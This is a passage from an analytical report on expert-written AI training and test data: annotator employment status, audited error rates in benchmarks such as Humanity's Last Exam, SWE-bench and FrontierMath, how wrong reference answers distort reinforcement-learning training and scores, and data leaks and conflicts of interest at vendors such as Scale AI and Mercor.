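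Human review could improve quality as well as fairness, because accurate graders can fail a short test with gold items by chance and be removed. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Almost half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The workers surveyed weren't annotators, but automated checks of expert work can also lead to false accusations.

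The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private channel where they can communicate and organise. Contractors could use it to clear up confusing instructions, but also to compare gold items.

The table shows how a network could make each practice look less like employment, and what it would lose.

| Practice | More like employment | Less like employment | What quality control loses |
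|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | Two weeks of training at fixed hours | A written specification with examples | Practice in applying unclear rules |
| Screen tracking | Screenshots all day | Saved drafts delivered with each problem | Some evidence of undeclared AI use |
| Time targets | Hourly pay that stops at the target | A negotiated price and delivery date | The incentive to take extra care |
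| Dismissal for low scores | Removal at any time | Rejecting faulty items and placing no further orders | The chance to stop a careless writer early |

### Judging only results, using an agency or hiring directly

A network that wants its workers to remain contractors can control the product and leave the method to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two weeks of training would raise the share of usable problems from 80 to 90 percent. Without the training, the network needs 1,250 problems instead of 1,111 to deliver 1,000 usable ones. If each problem takes four hours to write and another four to re-solve, the extra 139 take about 1,112 hours and cost $67,000 at $60 an hour. Training forty contractors would cost $192,000, so for a single order it is cheaper to reject more problems.

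That calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they miss half, 11 percent of the accepted problems are faulty without training and 5 percent with it. The network can still explain why it rejected a problem, as any customer might, but it can't easily correct a chemist's habits before they cause errors. In California, judging only results also doesn't help the network meet the second part of the test.

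A developer can also have a staffing agency employ the chemists. The agency can then train them, set their hours and dismiss them. But the law may treat the agency and the developer as joint employers, as the US labour board did with Accenture and Google. To reduce that risk, the developer's engineers might avoid instructing the chemists directly. If a chemist then asked whether a pH of 6.95 deserves partial credit, both the question and the answer would go through the agency, and some of the explanation might get lost.

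The agency also has to employ its workers rather than treat them as contractors. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Chiu secures $1 million settlement for workers misclassified by WorkWhile* describes an app that supplied businesses with temporary staff but treated them as contractors. Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in German food delivery, which would require platforms to employ couriers directly. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has raised the same idea. A similar ban in data work would rule out the agency option.

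Direct employment removes most of the conflict. Because the chemist is already an employee, a developer can require two weeks of training, set working hours and correct the chemist's methods without risking a misclassification claim. The developer still has to follow wage law. One full-time Scale worker alleged that the company's software didn't count meetings and phone calls as working time, and that pay for a task stopped when its time allotment ran out, according to Gazetteer SF. If an employer has to pay for every hour, it loses money when a target is unrealistic, so managers have a reason to find out how long careful work takes.

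### Specialists who want side work

Companies can reasonably argue that many specialists want flexible side work rather than another job. A surgeon might have three free hours on a Sunday, and her knowledge is current because she still operates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, says the new federal rule will let companies hire contractors with confidence and help sole proprietors stay in business.

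But employees can work flexible hours too. xAI advertises part-time tutor positions, and a network could employ the surgeon for three hours a week. The practical obstacles are the paperwork for such a small job and possibly her hospital's rules about second employers. The argument for contractor status is weaker for someone who works full time for one network and has to take whichever project comes up.

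Reed Smith's *Worker misclassification in telehealth* discusses a suit against Mochi Health, which treats its medical providers as contractors. The company will likely argue that the providers set their own schedules, work autonomously and run their own practices, and that they differ too much from one another for a class action. An expert network could argue the same about surgeons who write rubrics, but the more closely it supervises them, the less convincingly it can claim that they set their own schedules and work autonomously.

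## Error rates in expert-written data and their effect on models and scores

AI developers mainly care how many wrong answers reach their models. Vendors seldom publish error rates for the data they sell, so the best evidence comes from public datasets, mostly tests, which outsiders can recheck.

An early audit covered MMLU, a 57-subject test that students had compiled from free online material such as practice exams. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues re-checked 100 questions in each subject and estimated that 6.49 percent of the test's questions contained an error. The figure for virology was 57 percent, so a low average error rate doesn't rule out a high rate in one subject. Later tests used new and much harder questions, and auditors found more errors in them.

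### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in 2026. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The contributors were therefore neither employees nor hourly contractors, and most questions earned no prize money.

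A question qualified only if leading models of the time failed it, although a multiple-choice question could pass if one model answered it correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. As with stumpers, a wrong reference answer helps a question pass. If 3 percent (an invented figure) of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16 percent.

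Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and a second round selected the best questions. The reviewers focused on whether each question followed the guidelines and were not expected to verify the full solution.

Before releasing the test, the organisers had students from leading US universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions. When a student disputed an answer, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. After the first sample, the organisers also removed or revised other questions with similar faults. Their final estimate of the disagreement rate was 15.4 percent. With a sample of 200, the 95 percent interval is roughly 10 to 20 percent.

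FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, found a much higher figure in July 2025. It used its own literature-search agent and some outside experts to check 321 of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the other 20 percent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

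The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI replied that several experts had reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and disagreed with about 18 percent of them. Counting every question that even one expert disputed raised the figure to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result. The two organizations argued that a lone reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that settles a question, or may look for proof when the question calls only for the most plausible option. They added that some answers come from the contributor's own experiments and don't appear in the literature.

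An answer that rests on one person's laboratory experience is a weak basis for marking a model wrong, because nobody else can easily check it, though it is reasonable to want more than one reviewer, especially for obscure questions. Even by the organisers' own count, experts dispute more than one in six answers in these subjects.

The largest re-check came from Alibaba, the company that develops the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions in two stages:

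1. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and explanation separately, and several AI models tried to reproduce the answer. Alibaba's internal experts then decided which questions were sound. They kept 668 unchanged.
2. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent supplier teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

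The 73 percent figure is not the share of the test that was faulty. Some of the revised questions had mistakes only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many others had faulty notation. The uncertain group includes questions from the humanities and engineering, which the team mostly didn't try to repair.

The models' scores give a better estimate of the share of questions that were changed. Corrections to problems and answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38.0 percentage points on the changed questions and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only test. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26 percent of the test. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24 and 29 percent.

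Some mistakes were obvious. One reference answer put the cause of an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem. A chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so its equations had no solution.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Programming benchmarks, by contrast, come from programmers' fixes to real software. In each SWE-bench task, a model receives a problem report from an open-source project and has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. Those tests serve as the reference answer.

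In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks to remove unfair ones. Three people judged each task independently, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's second review of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team verified any fault they reported.

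They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

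The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole dataset, since OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model. But at least 16.4 percent of the dataset's tasks are faulty (82 of 500). Three independent reviews had missed these faults, although the reviewers were looking for this kind of problem. Unfair tests are probably easier to notice after seeing good solutions fail them.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks). In a parallel review, engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent), with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation.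 Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Faulty tests can also raise a model's score. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

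### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by expert mathematicians that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had mathematicians review each problem. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, according to Epoch AI. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems but assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious.

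The true figure was far higher. An internal audit found critical flaws in about a third of the problems, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, and people then examined every flagged problem. The revised version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

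Chance can't explain the difference. If 42 percent of the problems have errors, the probability of finding at most one in a random sample of 20 is about 3 in 10,000. Either the second reviewers missed most of the errors, or the later audit counted faults those reviewers would have accepted. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI was starting a benchmark auditing initiative.

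### A check of training data

Public audits of training data are less common. Zhu and Kang checked 600 random training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions in everyday English paired with the database queries that answer them (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). One author proposed each correction, and a second verified it. They corrected 372 examples, or 62 percent.

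A high error rate is plausible because everyday language is ambiguous. A request for a shop's "top customers", for instance, doesn't specify whether to rank them by spending or by number of orders. The two authors had to settle only two conflicts, but this is weaker evidence if the second author judged a finished correction instead of writing a separate one.

### Causes, and whether employment is one of them

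The table compares the four recent datasets. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each audit had its own definition of a fault.

| Dataset | Source of the items | Selection or review | Share faulted or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academics competing for prizes and authorship | Models had to fail; brief expert review | 15% disputed; about 26% changed |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programmers fixing real software | Three engineers per task | At least 16% |
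| FrontierMath | Expert mathematicians | Expert peer review | 42% |
| BIRD training sample | Human annotators | – | 62% |

Brief review is a likely cause of the errors in HLE, but it can't fully explain them, because SWE-bench Verified had three reviewers per task and still contained many faults. Another likely cause is that HLE rewarded contributors for writing questions that models failed. A question with a wrong answer key was more likely to pass that test than one with a correct key, and the contributor faced no penalty if reviewers noticed the error. Errors were also common in BIRD, which had no such incentive.

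Difficulty affects error rates because few people can check a very hard answer, but FrontierMath only partly supports this. Epoch AI corrected or removed 38 percent of the problems in the hardest tier and 43 percent of the rest, so the error rate didn't rise with difficulty within the set. However, even the easier problems are hard enough that few reviewers would solve them from scratch.

None of these audits compared employees with contractors, and none of the four datasets came from a developer's own team of annotators. A lower error rate in a future in-house dataset wouldn't show that employees are more accurate than contractors if the employees also had easier problems and more time. Zhai and colleagues combined two outside teams with internal judges but didn't report how often each group was right.

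In a fair comparison, both groups would write the same kind of problem with the same pay, deadline and training, and outside chemists would re-solve every problem without knowing who wrote it. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent, each group would need to write nearly 700 problems. At four hours to write a problem and four to re-solve it, the experiment would take about 11,000 hours and cost about $660,000 at $60 an hour. It would also measure only the effect of the contract itself, while the short training and tight deadlines that often come with contract work may do more harm.

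### What wrong answers do to a score

If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, a model's expected score is

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy on problems with correct reference answers and *m* is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. When 10 percent of the answers are wrong and no model ever matches them, models with true accuracies of 95 and 90 percent score 85.5 and 81. The gap between them shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5, and the order stays the same.

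The failures become much less informative, though. In a test of 1,000 problems, the better model now has 145 apparent failures. The reference answer is wrong in 100 of these cases, and the model is wrong in only 45. A developer reading through the failures to find the model's weaknesses would spend over two thirds of its time on errors in the test. A model that always answered correctly could not score above 90%.

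The models' ranking can change if one of them has learned the same mistakes that appear in the reference answers. Suppose a third model was trained on problems from the same chemists, who often use the shortcut from the acid problem. It gets 90 percent of the problems with correct reference answers right. On the 100 problems with wrong reference answers, it gives the same wrong answer as the reference 60 times and the correct answer 30 times.

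| Model | True accuracy | Score with 10% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85.5 |
| B | 90% | 81 |
| C, trained on data with the same errors | 84% | 87 |

Model C ranks first even though it is the least accurate. It outscores model A when it repeats more than 45 percent of the test's mistakes. A developer that buys training and test problems from the same people therefore risks ranking models wrongly, and a larger test won't reduce that risk.

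The corrections to HLE show how errors affect real scores. These models are no longer the newest, but each answered both the original and the corrected versions.

| Model | Whole text-only test: original | Corrected | Changed questions only: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
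| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

After correction, all the models scored higher on the whole test and their order didn't change, but DeepSeek's gap behind Gemini narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The errors had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

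Every model did better on the corrected questions than on the corrected test as a whole, and for DeepSeek the difference was 11 points. The selection rule would produce this difference, because HLE accepted questions only when models' answers didn't match the reference answer, so a question with a wrong reference could get in even if models could answer it correctly. The gains may still be somewhat too large, because AI models helped the auditors find faults and propose new answers, which would have favored answers that models tend to give.

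### What wrong answers teach a model

The effect on training depends on whether the model ever gives the same wrong answer. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, each of the model's attempts at a problem earns a reward, usually 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The method then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the whole group of attempts:

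advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts the acid problem 16 times and answers 6.98 ten times, 6.96 four times and 8 twice.

| Reference answer | Advantage of 6.98 | Advantage of 6.96 | Advantage of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
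| 6.98 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 6.96 (the common shortcut) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6.89 (a typing error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference contains the typing error, no attempt earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem, and the developer has wasted $240 and some computing time. If the reference contains the shortcut, training pushes the model away from the correct answer and strongly towards the mistake.

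Grading errors can also be random in that a grader sometimes rewards a wrong answer and sometimes rejects a right one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case mathematically and finds that the outcome depends on *J*, the share of correct answers the grader rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. If *J* is above zero, the model still learns, and the errors mostly slow it down. At zero, it makes no progress. Below zero, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. The researchers also trained models on programming tasks with artificial grading errors and found the predicted change at zero.

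A grader that makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time has a *J* of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and even one that is wrong 40 percent of the time has a *J* of 0.2. Careless graders are therefore less of a concern than shared mistakes, which can make *J* negative. With 6.96 as the reference answer, the grader rewards none of the ten correct attempts and four of the six wrong ones, so *J* for that problem is −0.67.

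Whether a few such problems harm the model depends on how they are spread across topics. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 chemistry problems have wrong reference answers. If these are unrelated mistakes across many topics, nine out of ten problems still reward sound chemistry. But if 90 of them are among the order's 100 problems on very dilute acids and bases, then 90 problems on that topic reward the shortcut and only 10 reward the correct method. The model becomes reliably wrong about that topic, though its overall score might barely change. The developer therefore learns little about this risk from an average error rate.

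### Experiments with wrong answers in training

Experimental results differ on how much wrong answers in training data matter. Zhu and Kang describe earlier work suggesting that they hardly matter. Shao and colleagues trained a model on answers that were supposedly all incorrect, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, came within 5 percent of that of a model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reported large improvements on the same test even when up to 40 percent of the rewards were randomly reversed.

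Zhu and Kang found that many of the supposedly incorrect answers in Shao and colleagues' data were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the automatic checker rejected other correct answers because of their format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and manual checks to remove 16.4 percent of the data. The cleaned set may still contain some correct answers, because their first look at 20 examples had found eight, or 40 percent. However, their last check of 100 examples found no mistakes in the final filter.

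They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers. Accuracy was 9.0 percent lower on MATH-500, 10.0 percent lower on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 percent lower on problems from the AMC than after training on correct answers. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. So Shao and colleagues' model may have improved partly from the correct answers in its data and partly from learning the required format.

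The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 percent when 10 percent of the answers were wrong to 9.8 percent when all of them were. If mathematics results carry over to chemistry, a developer whose chemists make mistakes in 10 percent of problems might therefore lose fairly little on average.

These wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so training rewarded the model for mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct answers, and its attempts became less varied. Something similar could happen if annotators secretly pasted in answers from the developer's own model. The rising reward during training would look like progress, even though the model was only becoming more likely to repeat its errors.

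Training on wrong answers also hurt the model when it had several attempts at each problem. When a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct, the model solved up to 6.1 percent fewer problems than it had before any of this training. It improved only when it had a single attempt. Training on correct answers increased the range of problems it could solve.

Random answers did even more harm. When the reference for each problem was a random whole number, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 percent below that of the untrained model. This seems to conflict with the typing-error example, in which a wrong reference has no effect. Accidental matches may explain the difference. In a group of 16 attempts, a single match gets an advantage of +3.9, which strongly pushes the model towards whatever it happened to write. If all the references are random, there are no problems with correct references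 to counteract these pushes. The result doesn't show that an occasional typing error in a mostly correct dataset is dangerous.

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from the different kinds of error they used. Lv and colleagues studied randomly reversed rewards, where the same answer can earn a reward one time and not the next, so the errors partly cancel. A wrong reference answer produces the same grading error every time. Zhu and Kang argue that repeated errors are more realistic because automatic graders usually apply fixed rules to a fixed answer. That is true of a chemistry problem with a numerical answer, but random reversals may be a better model of the errors hurried people make when grading essays.

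Zhu and Kang tested five published improvements to GRPO on data in which half the answers were wrong. All five performed about as well as basic GRPO on the same data, and on MATH-500 they scored more than 3 percent below basic GRPO trained on correct data. Some methods of correcting for wrong rewards require a known error rate and assume that errors are independent of the question. Neither condition is likely to hold when a buyer orders data on topics that vary widely in difficulty.

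The BIRD experiment comes closest to ordinary annotation work, because people made the mistakes. Zhu and Kang trained models on the 600 original examples and on corrected versions of them. Across five models, training on the originals gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy. Some of the difference could come from the corrections being more consistent in style, since one small team wrote them. The error rate was also 62 percent, far higher than a developer would hope to find in data it ordered.

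A developer could run the same comparison on a sample from its own supplier before paying to re-solve all 1,000 problems. It would train one small model on the original sample and another on a corrected copy, which would give some idea of whether re-solving the rest is worthwhile. The developer should measure accuracy on each topic and use test problems from different authors, because a test written by the same chemists could mark the model correct for repeating their mistakes.

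## Leaks and conflicts of interest

A set of chemistry problems can be free of errors and still make a poor test if a model saw some of them in training. Suppose a model would solve 70 percent of 1,000 problems it had never seen, but 200 of them were in its training data, and it gets 95 percent of those right. It scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75 percent and beats a rival that solves 73 percent without having seen any of them. Re-solving the problems wouldn't reveal the leak, because every reference answer is correct. A score can also mislead if the company that made or paid for the test gains from the result.

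### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages, according to Ticong. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google that described the weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak. xAI's files described at least ten projects, one of which had 700 prompts for improving conversation. Scale also exposed information about thousands of its contractors, including private email addresses next to ratings of their work.

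Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems. That protects later documents but not those people had already copied, so a developer can no longer trust exposed prompts as a secret test. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, so a stranger could have changed a scoring rule that every annotator on the project might then have applied.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

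The same month, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Customers often give Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported that Meta's rivals feared it would learn their research priorities. Even an order for problems can reveal a model's weaknesses, since a developer that asks for 1,000 problems on very dilute acids probably has a model that is bad at them.

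Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17 percent of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. According to Reuters' sources, Google now planned to leave Scale, and Microsoft and xAI were pulling back too.

Customers also had reasons other than Meta's stake to move away from Scale. OpenAI had started to reduce its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, a spokesperson said in Metz (2025), *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. Reuters' sources also said OpenAI had made its decision several months earlier, and Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. Neither report describes Meta seeing a rival's data.

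Scale's finance chief told CNBC (2025) that the company was "not captive to Meta", though its website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. Scale AI (2026) called 2025 its biggest year for revenue. In December 2026, however, it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI labs (Faisal, 2026).

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, one of the suppliers OpenAI had turned to instead, confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traced the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Hackers had planted code in the library to steal login details. Developers removed the code within hours, but by then it had affected thousands of companies.

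A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the hackers had also taken customers' datasets were unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Benzinga reported that OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its datasets had leaked.

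At least seven class-action suits followed the Mercor breach. The exposed information included contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Screenshots help a vendor catch undeclared use of AI, but they can also show the problem a contractor was writing, so a vendor that keeps them may have a second copy of the test to protect.

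A vendor can hold the secrets of many competing customers even if it has no large investor from the industry. Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it also plans to seek business from Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

A developer can limit the damage from a leak by splitting its order among several vendors. Suppose it orders 1,000 problems, and each vendor has an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a year (an invented figure). With one vendor, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 problems leak. With five vendors, the chance of at least one breach rises to 23 percent, but each breach exposes only 200 problems, which the developer can replace.

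### Specialists who work for several companies

Contractors, as well as hackers, can pass a problem to another company. Some work for several networks, like the screenwriter in Longreads who used four platforms within three months. Others do this work alongside a regular job, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

A chemist who spent four hours on a problem can earn another $240 by selling it to a second network. If the first buyer puts the problem in a test and the second buyer trains a model on it, that model has an unfair advantage on the test. If the chemist changes the acid and the concentration before reselling, a search for identical text won't find the copy. The two buyers could find it by comparing their collections, but competitors have good reasons to keep their tests private from each other. This secrecy also makes it hard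 to tell how common resale is.

Honest chemists also carry habits from one project to another. One who learned on an earlier project to award points for a "full explanation" may do so again on a project that requires short answers. A developer might buy its training data from one network and its test from another to keep them independent, without knowing that the same chemist wrote part of both. The model would then gain points on the test for repeating that chemist's mistakes. The developer could ask contractors about their other projects, but confidentiality agreements may forbid them to answer.

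Experts with regular jobs may also use material that belongs to their employers. A chemist at a drug company might base a problem on an unpublished reaction. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged in 2025 that the work contractors submit could compromise trade secrets. According to a Wall Street Journal report, one of the suits against Mercor alleges that clients' models were trained on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

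Networks can require a public source for each specialised fact in a reference answer. This protects employers' secrets and lets reviewers check each fact against its source, but it excludes some of the unpublished knowledge that makes working specialists valuable.

### Vendors that sell data and publish tests

Several data vendors also publish tests. Scale helped create Humanity's Last Exam, and Mercor and Handshake have both published tests of banking work. Scale charges customers for data and for evaluating models, according to Stock Analysis.

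A vendor can benefit from low scores, which suggest that developers need more of its data, and from a rise in a customer's score, which suggests that the data works. These incentives don't consistently favour high or low scores, but both encourage the vendor to test whatever it sells. For example, if Mercor has many bankers in its network, a test that shows models failing at banking is good advertising for it, even if every question is fair.

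Customers may also have an advantage on a vendor's test, because the same people may have written both the test and the customers' training data. Suppose a customer's model rises from 50 to 65 percent on the vendor's test after training on the vendor's data, but only from 50 to 55 percent on a similar test by someone else. The model may have learned more about the vendor's style than about banking. The customer should look at the smaller gain before ordering more data.

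### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

The best-documented conflict of interest concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, while most rivals scored around 2 percent. That day Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. An online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then objected that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding.

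Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

The contract also prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI without permission. It allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and said the organization should have insisted on being open with contributors. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access to the data before they took part.

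Besiroglu added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. A contributor replied that even a written agreement would be hard to check. Other commenters pointed out that a developer can gain from a test without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 300 problems, and each version has a true accuracy of 70 percent. If chance affects each score independently, the highest score will be about 75 percent on average. An OpenAI employee denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o3.

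Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm o3's score at first. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed it was genuine but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The held-back set of problems for that test wasn't finished. In April 2025 Epoch AI measured about 10 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The lower score isn't good evidence of cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better software, and that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290.

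### What held-back problems can show

If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on the others, the developer may have used the ones it saw. Epoch AI has published this comparison for two later OpenAI models.

| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solution | Solved when Epoch AI held it back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
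| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded from the first row that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that neither difference for the newer model was statistically significant.

These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a moderate advantage. The last row is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems OpenAI had solutions for. Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80 percent probability would take about 390 problems in each group, more than FrontierMath has in total. The comparisons were also made before Epoch AI corrected the many errors in the test.

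The two groups may also differ in difficulty. If the held-back Tier 4 problems are easier, a model could benefit from having seen the other problems and still score lower on those. Comparing the results with those of another developer's model would help to settle this. If, for example, Google's model scored 40 points higher on the held-back problems than on the others, and OpenAI's only 32 points higher, OpenAI's access to the other problems might have given its model an 8-point advantage on them.

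Withholding only the solutions is a weaker safeguard than withholding whole problems. OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve the 53 whose solutions it lacked.

A developer can fund work without owning it. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 without a confidentiality agreement, and Epoch AI kept the right to publish any result. Grok 4 scored 2 percent on Tier 4.

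### When the developer makes its own test

A developer that writes a test with its own staff doesn't have to send the problems to a vendor, and its staff shouldn't also be working for a rival. But it has a conflict of interest when it uses the test to evaluate its own models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first on OpenAI's own FrontierScience test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. The model may well have been the best, but OpenAI chose the questions, how to grade them and when to publish the test.

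Staff can introduce bias unintentionally by investigating only the problems their own model fails. They find the reference answers that wrongly count against the model but miss the ones that wrongly count in its favour. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, for example, covered only tasks that its model hadn't solved consistently. Reviewing equal numbers of passed and failed tasks, without knowing which model produced the results, would reduce this bias.

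In-house data can leak too. IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta paused a programme that collected employees' data to train AI, after private staff chats leaked. An in-house group isn't necessarily small or loyal either. That month, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described anger in a unit of 6,500 people after Meta drafted engineers to label data. Developers still need to limit which employees can open the test and record who does.

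### Remedies beyond secrecy

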